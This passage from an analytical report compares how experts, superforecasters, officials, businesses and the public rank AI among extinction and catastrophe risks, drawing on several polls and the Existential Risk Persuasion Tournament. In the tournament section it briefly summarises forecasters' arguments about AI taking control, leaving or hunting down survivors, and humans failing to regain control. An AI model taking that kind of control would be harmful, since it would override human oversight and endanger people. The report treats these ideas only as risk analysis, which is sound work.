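Distrust of the authorities is unlikely to have caused AI's rise to first place. Only 9% of the experts who picked AI thought the authorities were well prepared for it, but the share was already low, at 7% in 2023 and 11% in 2025, when AI ranked fourth. Matthieu Caillat, who runs technology and AI at AXA's operations company, attributes the rise to the speed of AI's development. Of the experts who picked AI, 54% called it a rapidly emerging risk, which fits his explanation. His explanation is still a guess, though, because Ipsos put this question to experts who had already picked AI as one of the biggest risks.

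AXA's choice of period probably also raised AI's rank. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, AI ranked 30th over the next two years but fifth over the next ten.

### The European exception

European experts ranked geopolitical instability first, climate change second and AI third. They had already put geopolitics above climate change in 2025, so this is more than a reaction to the events of one spring. The European public ranked geopolitical instability second, closer to the experts' view than the worldwide sample, which ranked it seventh.

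Within Europe, the gap between experts and the public can be wide. In Italy, experts rank AI third and the public ninth, according to Il Giornale's *Future Risks Report 2026* (2026). In Spain, the public ranks it eighth, Josep Alfonso of the AXA Foundation said at the Spanish launch, covered in El Español's *Los riesgos ligados a la IA y el cambio climático* (2026). Yet 75% of Spaniards feel vulnerable to AI, compared with 67% of people worldwide.

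These national figures make the worldwide comparison harder to interpret. Experts and the public place AI one rank apart worldwide but six ranks apart in Italy, where the experts rank it higher. The two worldwide samples also come from different sets of countries, 62 for the experts and 19 for the public, so a difference or similarity between them may partly reflect which countries each sample covers. Comparisons within one country avoid this problem.

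Italian experts consider AI one of the largest risks of the next decade, but they are also unusually hopeful about it. About 63% think it can help reduce risks, compared with 38% of European experts.

### Security specialists

Neither the UN nor AXA reports the views of security specialists separately. Two American publications come closer, but neither allows a direct comparison of AI with climate change or pandemics.

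In its annual Preventive Priorities Survey, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asks foreign-policy experts how likely various conflicts are in the coming year and how much each would affect US interests. AI can appear only as part of a conflict, for instance as a tool in a cyberattack. An expert who believed that AI would escape human control in 2035 could not report that belief in the survey, so a low rank for AI, or its absence, would not show that the expert disagreed with existential-risk researchers.

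The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment covers more than conflicts, but it describes dangers to the country in prose and doesn't score them on a common scale. Readers who want a ranking have to infer one from the order of the chapters or the space each subject gets, and both depend on how the agencies organise the document.

Separating AI from the threats it worsens is difficult in the other surveys too. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) lists AI as a risk of its own, but it also describes how generative AI makes fraud and impersonation more sophisticated, and it partly attributes the rise of energy risks to the electricity that AI needs. A cyber specialist who thinks AI will make attacks far worse could reasonably pick "cyber risks", which ranked fourth, and leave AI off the list. An army officer worried about autonomous weapons could pick geopolitical instability, which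 ranked third. Their votes would count towards those risks, though AI would be a large part of what they feared.

### Risks to companies

Business leaders also moved AI up their lists. In the German insurer Allianz's annual Risk Barometer, AI rose from 10th place to second in 2026. But the barometer ranks risks to companies, not to humanity.

Guillaume Borie, a senior AXA executive, said large companies keep raising three concerns about AI: adapting their workforce, working out who is liable when an algorithm causes damage, and dealing with cyber threats. Any of these could ruin a firm with little effect on the rest of the world. A threat to everyone's survival, however, doesn't fit well in a company's risk register, because the company can't insure against it or do much to prevent it.

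AXA's question is more relevant to this report because Ipsos asked about the impact on society, although most of AXA's experts work for a single company. The Allianz result shows that company directors now take AI seriously, but not how many of them share Ord's fears.

### Who still ranks other threats above AI?

AI came first in one 2026 survey and 12th in another. The respondents' jobs are one possible reason, and the surveys' methods are another. AXA's experts each chose five risks, so a risk can rank high if many of them consider it a top danger, whatever the others think. The UN's respondents rated every risk. Suppose half of a group thinks AI is among the greatest dangers and the other half thinks it is hype. AI would then appear on half of the group's lists of five, which could be enough to come first among 20 options. If the same people rated every risk, the sceptics' low scores would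 pull AI down towards the middle. Nobody has put AXA's question to the UN's respondents, so the effect of the method is unknown.

Up to 2025, specialists in existential risk generally put AI first and other elites did not. In 2026 this pattern still holds for the UN's respondents, who put climate inaction first and war well above AI, and for AXA's European experts, but no longer for AXA's worldwide panel. There is too little evidence to say whether it holds for security specialists.

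Even where experts' rankings of AI now match, their reasons may differ. When AXA's experts picked AI, they most often cited human rights, bias and the misuse of data. These concerns are very different from the loss of control that led Ord to put AI at the top of his table.

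## Where does the general public put AI?

The public usually ranks AI fifth or lower in polls about what might wipe out humanity, far behind nuclear war and climate change. AI now ranks much higher in polls that ask more generally what worries people, and it came third in one American survey from 2026.

### Ratings from before ChatGPT

In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults for an Oxford research group that is now the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Each respondent rated about five risks from a list of 15. They first estimated the chance of each risk "happening globally within the next 10 years", choosing from bands such as 20–40%. They then rated the harm it would do to several countries or industries in that time, from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). GovAI's *Appendix B* gives the wording of the questions, and the table shows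 some of the averages from *Appendix C*.

| Risk | Average likelihood | Average impact |
|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 69% | 2.87 |
| Cyber attacks | 68% | 2.85 |
| Extreme weather events | 65% | 2.73 |
| Conflict between major countries | 60% | 2.68 |
| Failure to address climate change | 56% | 2.25 |
| Spread of infectious diseases | 50% | 2.69 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 49% | 3.04 |
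| Harmful consequences of AI | 45% | 2.29 |

AI tied with synthetic biology as the least likely of the 15 risks, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower for impact. Multiplying likelihood by impact puts AI last.

The order is more informative than the percentages. All 15 averages fell between 45% and 69%, which suggests that many respondents stayed near the middle of the scale. "Harmful consequences" could mean almost anything, so the 45% for AI is not an estimate of a catastrophe. Climate change probably scored low for impact partly because of the ten-year limit and because the list had a separate entry for extreme weather, which scored much higher.

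Zhang and Dafoe compared these answers with the World Economic Forum's expert survey from the same year. Both groups thought extreme weather, natural disasters and cyber attacks were the three most likely risks, and that weapons of mass destruction would do the most harm. But the Forum's experts put the failure to deal with climate change among their top five risks for both likelihood and impact, while the American public put it last for impact.

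The public and the Forum's experts did not clearly disagree about AI. The Forum combined AI with synthetic biology and geo-engineering in a single entry, which was not in the experts' top five for likelihood or impact. The public's low placement of AI was therefore not unusual in 2018. Existential-risk researchers stood out by placing it high, as they had in Sandberg and Bostrom's survey ten years earlier.

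### AI as a cause of human extinction

In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll of Americans, 4% would pick AI as the most likely cause of extinction, the lowest share for any threat listed. Nuclear war ranked first, followed by climate change, asteroids, and then a pandemic at 8%.

Two weeks earlier, YouGov had asked 1,000 adult US citizens about nine possible causes of extinction, one at a time. AI ranked fifth, with 46% at least somewhat concerned about it. Nuclear weapons and world war led with 66% each, followed by a pandemic at 53% and climate change at 52%. AI was six points behind climate change when people could express concern about both. The gap was much larger in Rethink Priorities' poll, largely because people had to choose one.

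AI ranked lower on likelihood than on concern, falling to seventh when YouGov ordered the causes by the share of people who thought them at least somewhat likely. More people thought an asteroid was likely to end humanity than thought AI was, but more were concerned about AI. The gap was even larger for an "act of God", which 62% thought likely and 42% were concerned about, perhaps because some believers expect the end of the world without dreading it.

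YouGov's absolute figures call for some caution. Before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about human extinction in general, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet 46% were concerned about extinction caused by AI, which is only one way it could happen. YouGov sees this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more probable than the broader event that includes it. Naming a threat apparently makes it more worrying. This should affect the rankings less than the percentages, since YouGov named all nine causes.

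YouGov has also asked people to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a longer list. It asked 1,128 American citizens in August 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence*) and another 1,101 that September (*The Rapture*). An earlier British version dates from 2023. Elsey and Moss used an open question in *British public perception of existential risks* (2024). That summer, they asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next 100 years, and weighted the answers to match the population.

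| Cause | Britain 2023, from a list | Britain 2024, open answers | US August 2025, from a list | US September 2025, from a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 42% | 55% | 51% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% | 34% | 35% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 37% | 26% | 26% |
| Asteroid or other cosmic event | 20% | 25% | 22% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% | 16% | 12% |

The first four threats always ranked above AI, in both countries and with both kinds of question. Their order is less stable. Climate change came first in the open answers, but Elsey and Moss counted weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, separately from war in general. Combining these two categories gives 75%, well ahead of the 65% for climate change and other environmental problems together.

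Of the five threats, only AI and nuclear war had a smaller share in the open answers than in YouGov's British list. Nuclear war's share was probably smaller because many people just wrote "war". AI's smaller share is more surprising. Nearly everyone in the open survey named three threats, while people choosing from YouGov's list seem to have picked about two, so AI's share should have been larger in the open survey, all else being equal.

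Elsey and Moss suggest that the list may have put AI into some people's minds. Or people may think of AI unprompted but leave it out for fear of looking silly, until they see it on a pollster's list and realize that it is an acceptable answer.

There is a little evidence that some people hide their worry about AI for fear of looking silly. In its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities asked Americans to guess what percentage of other Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years. People may be more candid about what others think than about their own views. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, but only an estimated 9% held this view when asked directly. Some respondents may have been hiding their own belief, or they may have overestimated other people's fears. Rethink Priorities could not tell which.

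Answers to open-ended questions in other countries give similar figures. According to Elsey and Moss, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of these risks, found that about 7% of its American respondents and 11% of its Dutch respondents named AI among their top three causes of extinction by 2100. A small but noticeable minority therefore names AI without being prompted.

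### Do these polls contradict the specialists?

80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* compares the organisation's list of problems with one such poll. The organisation's top two problems, AI and catastrophic pandemics, both ranked below several other threats in the poll. 80,000 Hours was not surprised, because its list also depends on how neglected each problem is. It also wondered whether respondents knew that engineered pandemics seem more dangerous than natural ones.

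Neglectedness can't explain the whole difference. 80,000 Hours thinks climate change is very unlikely to cause human extinction, whereas about a third of Americans picked it as one of the most likely causes. This disagreement would remain even if every problem on the list received the same funding and attention.

Asteroids may be the clearest conflict between specialists and the public. Ord's estimate for AI is more than ten thousand times his estimate for an asteroid or comet, which is 1 in a million. Yet asteroids rank above AI in every column of the table.

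YouGov's question had no time limit, and a huge asteroid is quite likely to hit the Earth over hundreds of millions of years, so someone thinking on that scale could reasonably pick it. That reasoning doesn't apply to the British open question, which covered only the next century. But people were writing down what came to mind, and books and films have told the story of an asteroid killing off the dinosaurs for decades. Their answers may show how familiar each story is as much as how probable they think it is.

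### RAND's two studies of six threats

Specialists' rankings are hard to compare with the public's, largely because the lists of threats differ. But the American research organisation RAND has covered the same six threats in an expert assessment and in a survey of US adults: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes.

RAND (2024) prepared the assessment at the request of the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the research arm of the Department of Homeland Security. It reviewed what is known about each threat and counted natural and engineered pandemics as one threat. In its newsletter, RAND reported that global catastrophic risk had increased in recent years and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. It did not expect the risk from supervolcanoes or from asteroid and comet strikes to increase, so the increase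 must come from one or more of the other four threats, which human activity can cause or worsen.

RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* surveys how the public sees the risks of these six catastrophes. The survey covers the same threats as the assessment, but the assessment does not rank them by probability, so readers can compare the public's views only with RAND's account of each threat and of whether the danger is growing. RAND had a good reason not to rank the threats, since a single ranking would make estimates for supervolcanoes, which geologists can base on past eruptions, look no more reliable than estimates for AI.

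### General worry in 2025 and 2026

AI ranks much higher in surveys about fear. Chapman University in California regularly asks Americans how much they fear each item on a long list. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* covers the results published in October 2026 from a survey carried out that spring. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year, and another world war came second. AI "harming the political process" was third and AI "hurting the economy" was seventh. AI had never been in the top ten before.

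Climate change ranked well below both. It was only just ahead of two other AI fears in the top 25, that AI will replace people at work and that it will harm personal relationships. The fear that AI will damage the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which were 18th.

This result is hard to compare with the extinction polls because Chapman listed at least five entries for AI, each tied to something else that people care about. Someone who already fears corrupt politicians may also fear what AI will do to politics, and someone who fears a financial collapse may fear what it will do to the economy. Each entry had its own chance of reaching the top ten. A single entry for AI might have ranked higher or lower than third.

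Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about their top concerns for the next five years. Just over a third chose the development of AI, more than chose immigration, energy security or rivalry between states, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. The public sample in AXA's 2026 survey also ranked AI well above geopolitical instability.

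Not every large survey of threats includes AI. *Americans’ views of global threats differ by party, age* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reports on a March 2025 survey that asked 3,605 American adults about five possible threats to their country, none of which was AI. Of those surveyed, 70% considered false information online a major threat, 61% terrorism and 51% climate change. The other two threats were the global economy and the spread of infectious diseases. Pew asked about the same five topics in 24 other countries.

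Because respondents could not choose AI, a list of this kind does not show that people worry more about misinformation than about AI. Some of those who fear false information may also be thinking of what AI can write. Pew's figures are still useful for comparing groups, because they show how much opinion on climate change varies with age and party.

### Party, age and country

Politics affects AI's rank mainly because Democrats worry much more than Republicans about climate change. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 56% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans picked climate change as a likely cause of extinction, while 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans picked AI. AI therefore ranked above climate change among Republicans and far below it among Democrats. In Pew's survey, 78% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called climate change a major threat.

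People who don't pick climate change have more room on a list of three for another threat, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Republicans are more afraid of AI. Elsey and Moss noticed the same pattern in Britain, where voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name AI most often and were much less likely to name climate change. They suspected that the limit of three choices might explain the pattern and suggested asking people to rate each threat separately.

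YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology would end the human race, without making them choose between this and other threats. 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. "A technology" is broader than AI, so this isn't a perfect test, but it supports the idea that when people have to choose among threats, Republicans pick AI more often because they have places left to fill on their lists.

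Nuclear war fits this explanation too. When Rethink Priorities allowed only one choice in 2023, Republicans picked nuclear war more often than Democrats did. In 2025, YouGov allowed three choices, so Democrats could pick both nuclear war and climate change. The difference disappeared, with 55% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats choosing nuclear war.

Younger adults are more concerned about AI than older adults. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. The age gap was about as large for climate change, but there was no gap for nuclear weapons or world war. Young adults also thought extinction of any kind was more likely in the near future than older adults did.

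In August 2025, AI came third among Americans under 30, with 21%, behind nuclear war at 61% and climate change at 49%. Its third place is uncertain because it was only a point ahead of a pandemic and fewer than 300 respondents were in this age group. Among those aged 65 and over, AI came seventh with 11%, behind threats including the death of the bees.

Younger people worry more about AI than older people do, but they also worry more about climate change, so AI still ranks below it. In another American survey, Rethink Priorities asked about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among respondents, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. The most common reason for disagreeing, given by 36% of those who disagreed, was that other problems matter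 more. Many named climate change, and younger people were especially likely to say that AI should not come first.

Differences between countries are harder to interpret. Public First found the most negative views of AI's effect on society in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive, ahead of people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. These answers don't show how people in each country rank AI among threats, because someone who expects AI to improve society overall may still think it more dangerous than climate change or war.

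### Has AI risen in the extinction polls?

The evidence up to the autumn of 2025 shows no clear rise in public concern. In late 2024, YouGov again asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. MarketingProfs reported that 36% were at least somewhat concerned, down from 46% in April 2023. The 2023 figure may have been unusually high because the poll came just after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development, when AI was getting heavy news coverage.

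The share of respondents who picked AI from YouGov's longer list fell from 16% in August 2025 to 12% a month later, and AI dropped from fifth place to seventh. Each poll had a margin of error of almost four points, so the change may be due to chance. The September survey also began with questions about God, the Bible and the Rapture, the event in which some Christians believe the faithful will be taken up to heaven. Some people had predicted it would happen that week. These questions may have affected what respondents had in mind when they reached the one about extinction. Either way, the polls don't suggest that AI was catching up with nuclear war.

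None of these rankings is recent enough to settle the matter. Chapman and AXA ran their surveys in the spring and early summer of 2026, more than half a year after YouGov's September poll, and AI may have risen as a feared cause of extinction since then. The two kinds of fear also overlap, as many people in Public First's poll described AI taking control.

One 2026 survey asked about extinction without ranking its causes. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered American voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The magazine The Argument polled them between 29 May and 3 June. YouGov found that a quarter of Americans thought the same of climate change. The two polls differ in wording and sample, so the two-point gap may not reflect a real difference. Still, the shares are strikingly close, given that two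 or three times as many people pick climate change as pick AI from a list. People who think both could end humanity may still consider climate change more likely to do so.

Believing that AI could cause extinction does not seem to make voters treat it as a political priority. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI, while about 2% thought it was likely and did name AI. So around 7% of those who expected extinction named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are rough because of rounding, but the difference is small.

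People may treat extinction this way whatever its cause. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority, and 63% agreed. When they asked another 251 to rank reducing that risk against seven other aims, it came sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and above only better transport and fewer car crashes.

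## Do the groups disagree about how probable an AI catastrophe is?

The groups disagree, but the differences in their probability estimates don't match the differences in their rankings. Specialists' estimates of the probability that AI will cause extinction are several times higher than superforecasters', yet both groups rank AI well above nuclear war. The public usually ranks AI low but often gives it a probability at least as high as specialists do.

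### How the tournament worked

Much of the evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues analysed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and released the results in 2023. Roughly half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

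Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements. Specialists were hard to recruit and even harder to retain, since the work took months on top of their jobs. About 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The organisers warned that the specialists were not representative of their fields, and many had links with effective altruism.

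Participants estimated the probability of both catastrophe (more than 10% of humans dead within five years) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left). Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's analysis of the results, points out that the Black Death and the Mongol conquests each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, so neither would count as a catastrophe. A future in which AI systems took permanent control and left most people alive would not count either, although Ord would call that an existential catastrophe.

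The tournament had four stages. Participants made their own forecasts, explained their reasoning in writing, and then revised both in teams. The tournament had 59 questions, many about events in the next few years, and the organisers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15.

Paying people for accurate forecasts about extinction is difficult because nobody would be alive to collect a prize if it happened, and survival until 2100 would hardly show whether 3% or 0.4% had been the better forecast. For dates after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the others' forecasts and earn a reward for coming close. If everyone expects the others to reason well, the best strategy is to look for the most reasonable answer. The organisers also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments.

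In both groups, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This is a weak reason to trust the lower estimates. Superforecasters scored better than specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while both groups predicted specialists about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so their scores may partly reflect how well they know each other.

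### Specialists and superforecasters

The table shows the median forecasts for 2100. In the specialists' column, the AI figure comes from AI specialists and the nuclear war figure comes from nuclear war specialists.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters | Specialists' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
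| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that specialists and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. This is true in percentage points, since the gap is 2.6 points for extinction by AI and about half a point for extinction by nuclear war. But specialists gave both threats a probability seven or eight times as high as superforecasters did, so in relative terms they disagreed about nuclear war almost as much as about AI.

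A group's ranking depends on how its estimates compare with each other. Specialists thought AI 5.5 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and superforecasters thought it about five times as likely. Both groups therefore rank AI above nuclear war by a similar ratio, even though their estimates for AI differ eightfold.

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said this may be because people have different beliefs about how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone who thinks civilisation is fragile will give higher estimates for every threat without changing their order.

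The groups also differed less on spending priorities than on probabilities. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending money on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that after the tournament superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risks than to AI.

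The groups agreed much more when they could base their forecasts on past events. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of major natural plagues, for which there are centuries of records. Specialists put the chance of one by 2100 at 8% and superforecasters at 4%. The two groups also gave similar forecasts of global warming. They disagreed most about things that had never happened, including global nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI catastrophe.

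### Why the estimates for AI differ

For AI to cause extinction by 2100, someone has to build a powerful enough system, the system has to act against people, and it has to succeed against nearly all of them. The groups could disagree about how likely any of these steps is.

The two groups disagreed somewhat about AI progress. Many superforecasters suspected that recent advances were the latest round of hype in a field that had often disappointed. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist by 2070. They defined it as AI that can cheaply do all human work, or that changes the world about as much. On this assumption, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table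 because only some participants replied, including just over 20 AI specialists.

The gap narrowed from about ninefold to sixfold when everyone assumed AGI would be built. Doubts about AGI therefore explain only part of the gap, and the groups must also disagree about what would happen after someone built AGI.

Much of the argument was about how hard it is to kill everyone. Several teams wrote that AI would have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it. One compared people in remote places to raccoons, which an AI fighting humanity would presumably leave alone. Another noted that about two million people live in the Sahara, and the tournament's definition of extinction allowed only 5,000 survivors worldwide. Forecasters also expected armed forces to resist. Forecasters with higher estimates replied that people would hand AI control of critical systems because doing so was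 efficient, and that humans would struggle to regain control if AI improved quickly.

The argument about survivors applies at least as well to nuclear weapons, which can't track people down, and this may be why even sceptical forecasters rank AI first among extinction risks. The argument also means that the estimates depend heavily on the definition, since a forecaster could think AI quite likely to take control of the future but very unlikely to kill the last few thousand people.

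Estimates also differ greatly within each group, which the medians don't show. Some superforecasters gave AI estimates billions of times higher than others did. Most of the 29 AI specialists who answered gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Readers therefore can't infer much about someone's estimate just from knowing that the person is an AI specialist.

Results so far don't show which group to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

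### Anchoring in the public's estimates

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who are more educated than the public as a whole. When they answered in percentages, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, close to the specialists' 6%. Their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%, five times the superforecasters' figure and two-thirds of the specialists'.

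By these numbers, educated Americans seem nearly as worried about AI as specialists are, but they gave far lower probabilities in the "1 in X" version of the question. Their median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

Anchoring is the tendency for people's estimates to move towards numbers they have recently seen. Before the "1 in X" question, people saw examples of rare events, including a 1-in-10-million chance that a newborn will become US president, which could easily have pulled answers down. But percentages can act as an anchor too, because in daily life people mostly use them for chances between 1% and 99%. Someone who considers extinction almost impossible may therefore write 1%, the smallest percentage that comes to mind. If that person means one in a million, the answer is 10,000 times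 too high.

The organisers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the estimates. It also can't show which set of answers is closer to what people believe. Anyone who cites either the 2% or the 1 in 30 million as evidence of how seriously the public takes extinction by AI has to explain why the other figure doesn't count.

Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute about plans for a second tournament, describes a more general tendency to treat very small probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked to think about an unlikely event. The question itself can therefore change the answer. Similarly, Americans greatly overestimated the size of small groups in the population when YouGov asked about them, even though these are facts they could look up.

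Specialists may be influenced in the same way. An employee of the institute argued that they would be harder to sway because most already had views on these risks, and that superforecasters were used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but the organisers didn't run the "1 in X" experiment on either group. The tournament's background material on AI also listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were 5%. The AI specialists' median of 3% is close to that, though they may have had their own good reasons for it.

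Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low. He still thought it useful to record the forecasts and compare the groups.

### Higher estimates from the public

In a separate survey, Rethink Priorities asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was even higher, at around 15% (Elsey and Moss). This is five times the AI specialists' median in the tournament and nearly 40 times the superforecasters'. It is also three times the college graduates' estimate for extinction from all causes combined, which makes it hard to treat either survey as a measurement of a stable public belief.

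The median answer was about 15%, but the most common was about 1%. Many people gave very low estimates and half gave about 15% or more, so the median describes neither group well. Answers in words also gave a different impression from numerical estimates. In Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, 46% of respondents said extinction by AI within fifty years was "not at all likely", the lowest answer available.

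In these surveys, the specialists and the public did not answer the same questions. But Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, gave both groups the same questionnaire. In October 2023 they surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters about 18 things that advanced AI might cause "in the next decade or two". These included job losses, discrimination, cyberattacks, a war between the US and China, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Respondents answered for each one using a slider from 0% to 100%.

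On average, voters rated the scenarios as both more likely and more harmful than the experts did. The difference in likelihood held for the existential scenarios, which were extinction, the collapse of civilisation and oppressive rule by AI. Both groups answered on the same slider, so the question format can't easily explain the difference, though people less familiar with probabilities may use the slider differently. Voters were also more likely to want AI development slowed or paused, which fits their higher estimates.

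The experts' answers are less certain to represent their field. Gruetzemacher and colleagues emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 1.5% took part. People with unusually strong views in either direction may have been more willing to reply. The researchers also could not tell whether the experts were playing down risks they might be helping to create or voters were overestimating dramatic risks such as terrorism.

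Surveys of self-selected groups can produce far higher estimates than any of these. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people who had attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI development continued unimpeded. Because these respondents chose to attend, their estimates don't represent public opinion.

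### Absolute and relative probability

If many Americans think AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction, it seems strange that only 4% picked it as the most likely cause. Specialists in the tournament gave AI a much lower probability but ranked it above nuclear war.

A threat's rank depends on how a person's probability estimate for it compares with their estimates for other threats, not on the size of the estimate alone. Someone can therefore give AI a high probability and still rank it low if they give other threats even higher probabilities. With the tournament and its public survey, we can compare median estimates for extinction by 2100 caused by AI and by nuclear war.

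| Group | AI | Nuclear war | AI's figure divided by nuclear war's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 3% | 0.55% | 5.5 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 5.1 |
| College graduates, answering in percentages | 2% | 2% | 1 |

The college graduates gave AI a probability of 2%, about five times the superforecasters' 0.38%. They also gave nuclear war 2%, which was 27 times the superforecasters' figure. The superforecasters therefore put AI far ahead of nuclear war, while the graduates ranked the two equally. The graduates' estimate for AI was much closer to the specialists' estimate, but the superforecasters agreed with the specialists on the order of the threats.

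The medians are tied, but in the 2023 poll ten times as many people picked nuclear war as picked AI. Part of the difference may be because one sample consisted only of graduates and because the poll had no time limit. Asking people for a single top pick can also exaggerate small differences. A person who puts nuclear war at 2.1% and AI at 2% will pick nuclear war. If most people give nuclear war a slightly higher probability, it wins easily, but rounding to whole percentages would hide that difference in the medians.

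YouGov's April 2023 poll, which described likelihood in words, shows the same pattern. Of its respondents, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and 70% said the same of nuclear war. Although AI's share was high, it ranked only seventh of the nine causes.

Relative estimates may also be more stable than absolute ones. When college graduates answered in percentages, their median for AI was 40% of their median for extinction from any cause. In the "1 in X" format, both medians were lower by a factor of more than half a million, but the ratio rose only to 50%. These ratios don't show what share of the total risk any individual attributed to AI, because they compare group medians. Morris proposes a similar approach for future research, asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

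People who answer the Existential Risk Observatory's open question also compare threats, because they list three causes of extinction in order of probability. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* found that 24% included AI among the three, up from about 7% in an earlier round. Some of the rest may not have thought of AI, and others may have considered it quite probable but less so than three other threats.

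### Which gaps does probability explain?

The tournament's specialists put the probability of extinction by AI about eight times as high as its superforecasters did. That difference explains why the specialists were more alarmed, but both groups ranked AI first.

Ord and the superforecasters, by contrast, disagree far more about AI than about nuclear war. His 0.1% for nuclear war is close to their 0.074%, but his 10% for AI is 26 times their 0.38%. Some of this gap must come from his definition, which includes a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive, while theirs does not. But his definition is equally broad for nuclear war, where it makes little difference. So he rates an AI catastrophe a hundred times as likely as a nuclear one, and they rate it only five times as likely, mainly because his probability for AI is higher. They disagree even more about engineered pandemics, which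 he put at about 3% and they put at 0.01%, so he ranked these above nuclear war and they ranked them below it.

The public ranks AI below other threats at least partly because it gives a high probability to nuclear war and other causes of extinction. A low estimate for AI does not explain the ranking. In most of the surveys that used percentages or sliders, the public's estimates for AI were at least close to the experts', and often higher. Changing the ranking would require persuading people either that AI is even more dangerous than they think or that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors.

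Voters think AI disasters are more likely than AI researchers do. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not ask either group about nuclear war, pandemics or climate change from causes other than AI, so their study can't show where AI researchers would rank AI among these threats.

It is even harder to tell how probable officials and business leaders think an AI catastrophe is. The UN survey combined likelihood with severity, and AXA's panel picked threats by their potential impact, so neither survey gives a probability to compare with the specialists' 3%. The UN's respondents may have ranked AI 12th because they thought a catastrophe was improbable, or because they were thinking of more immediate harms and hardly considered extinction.

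## Do they disagree about when it might happen?

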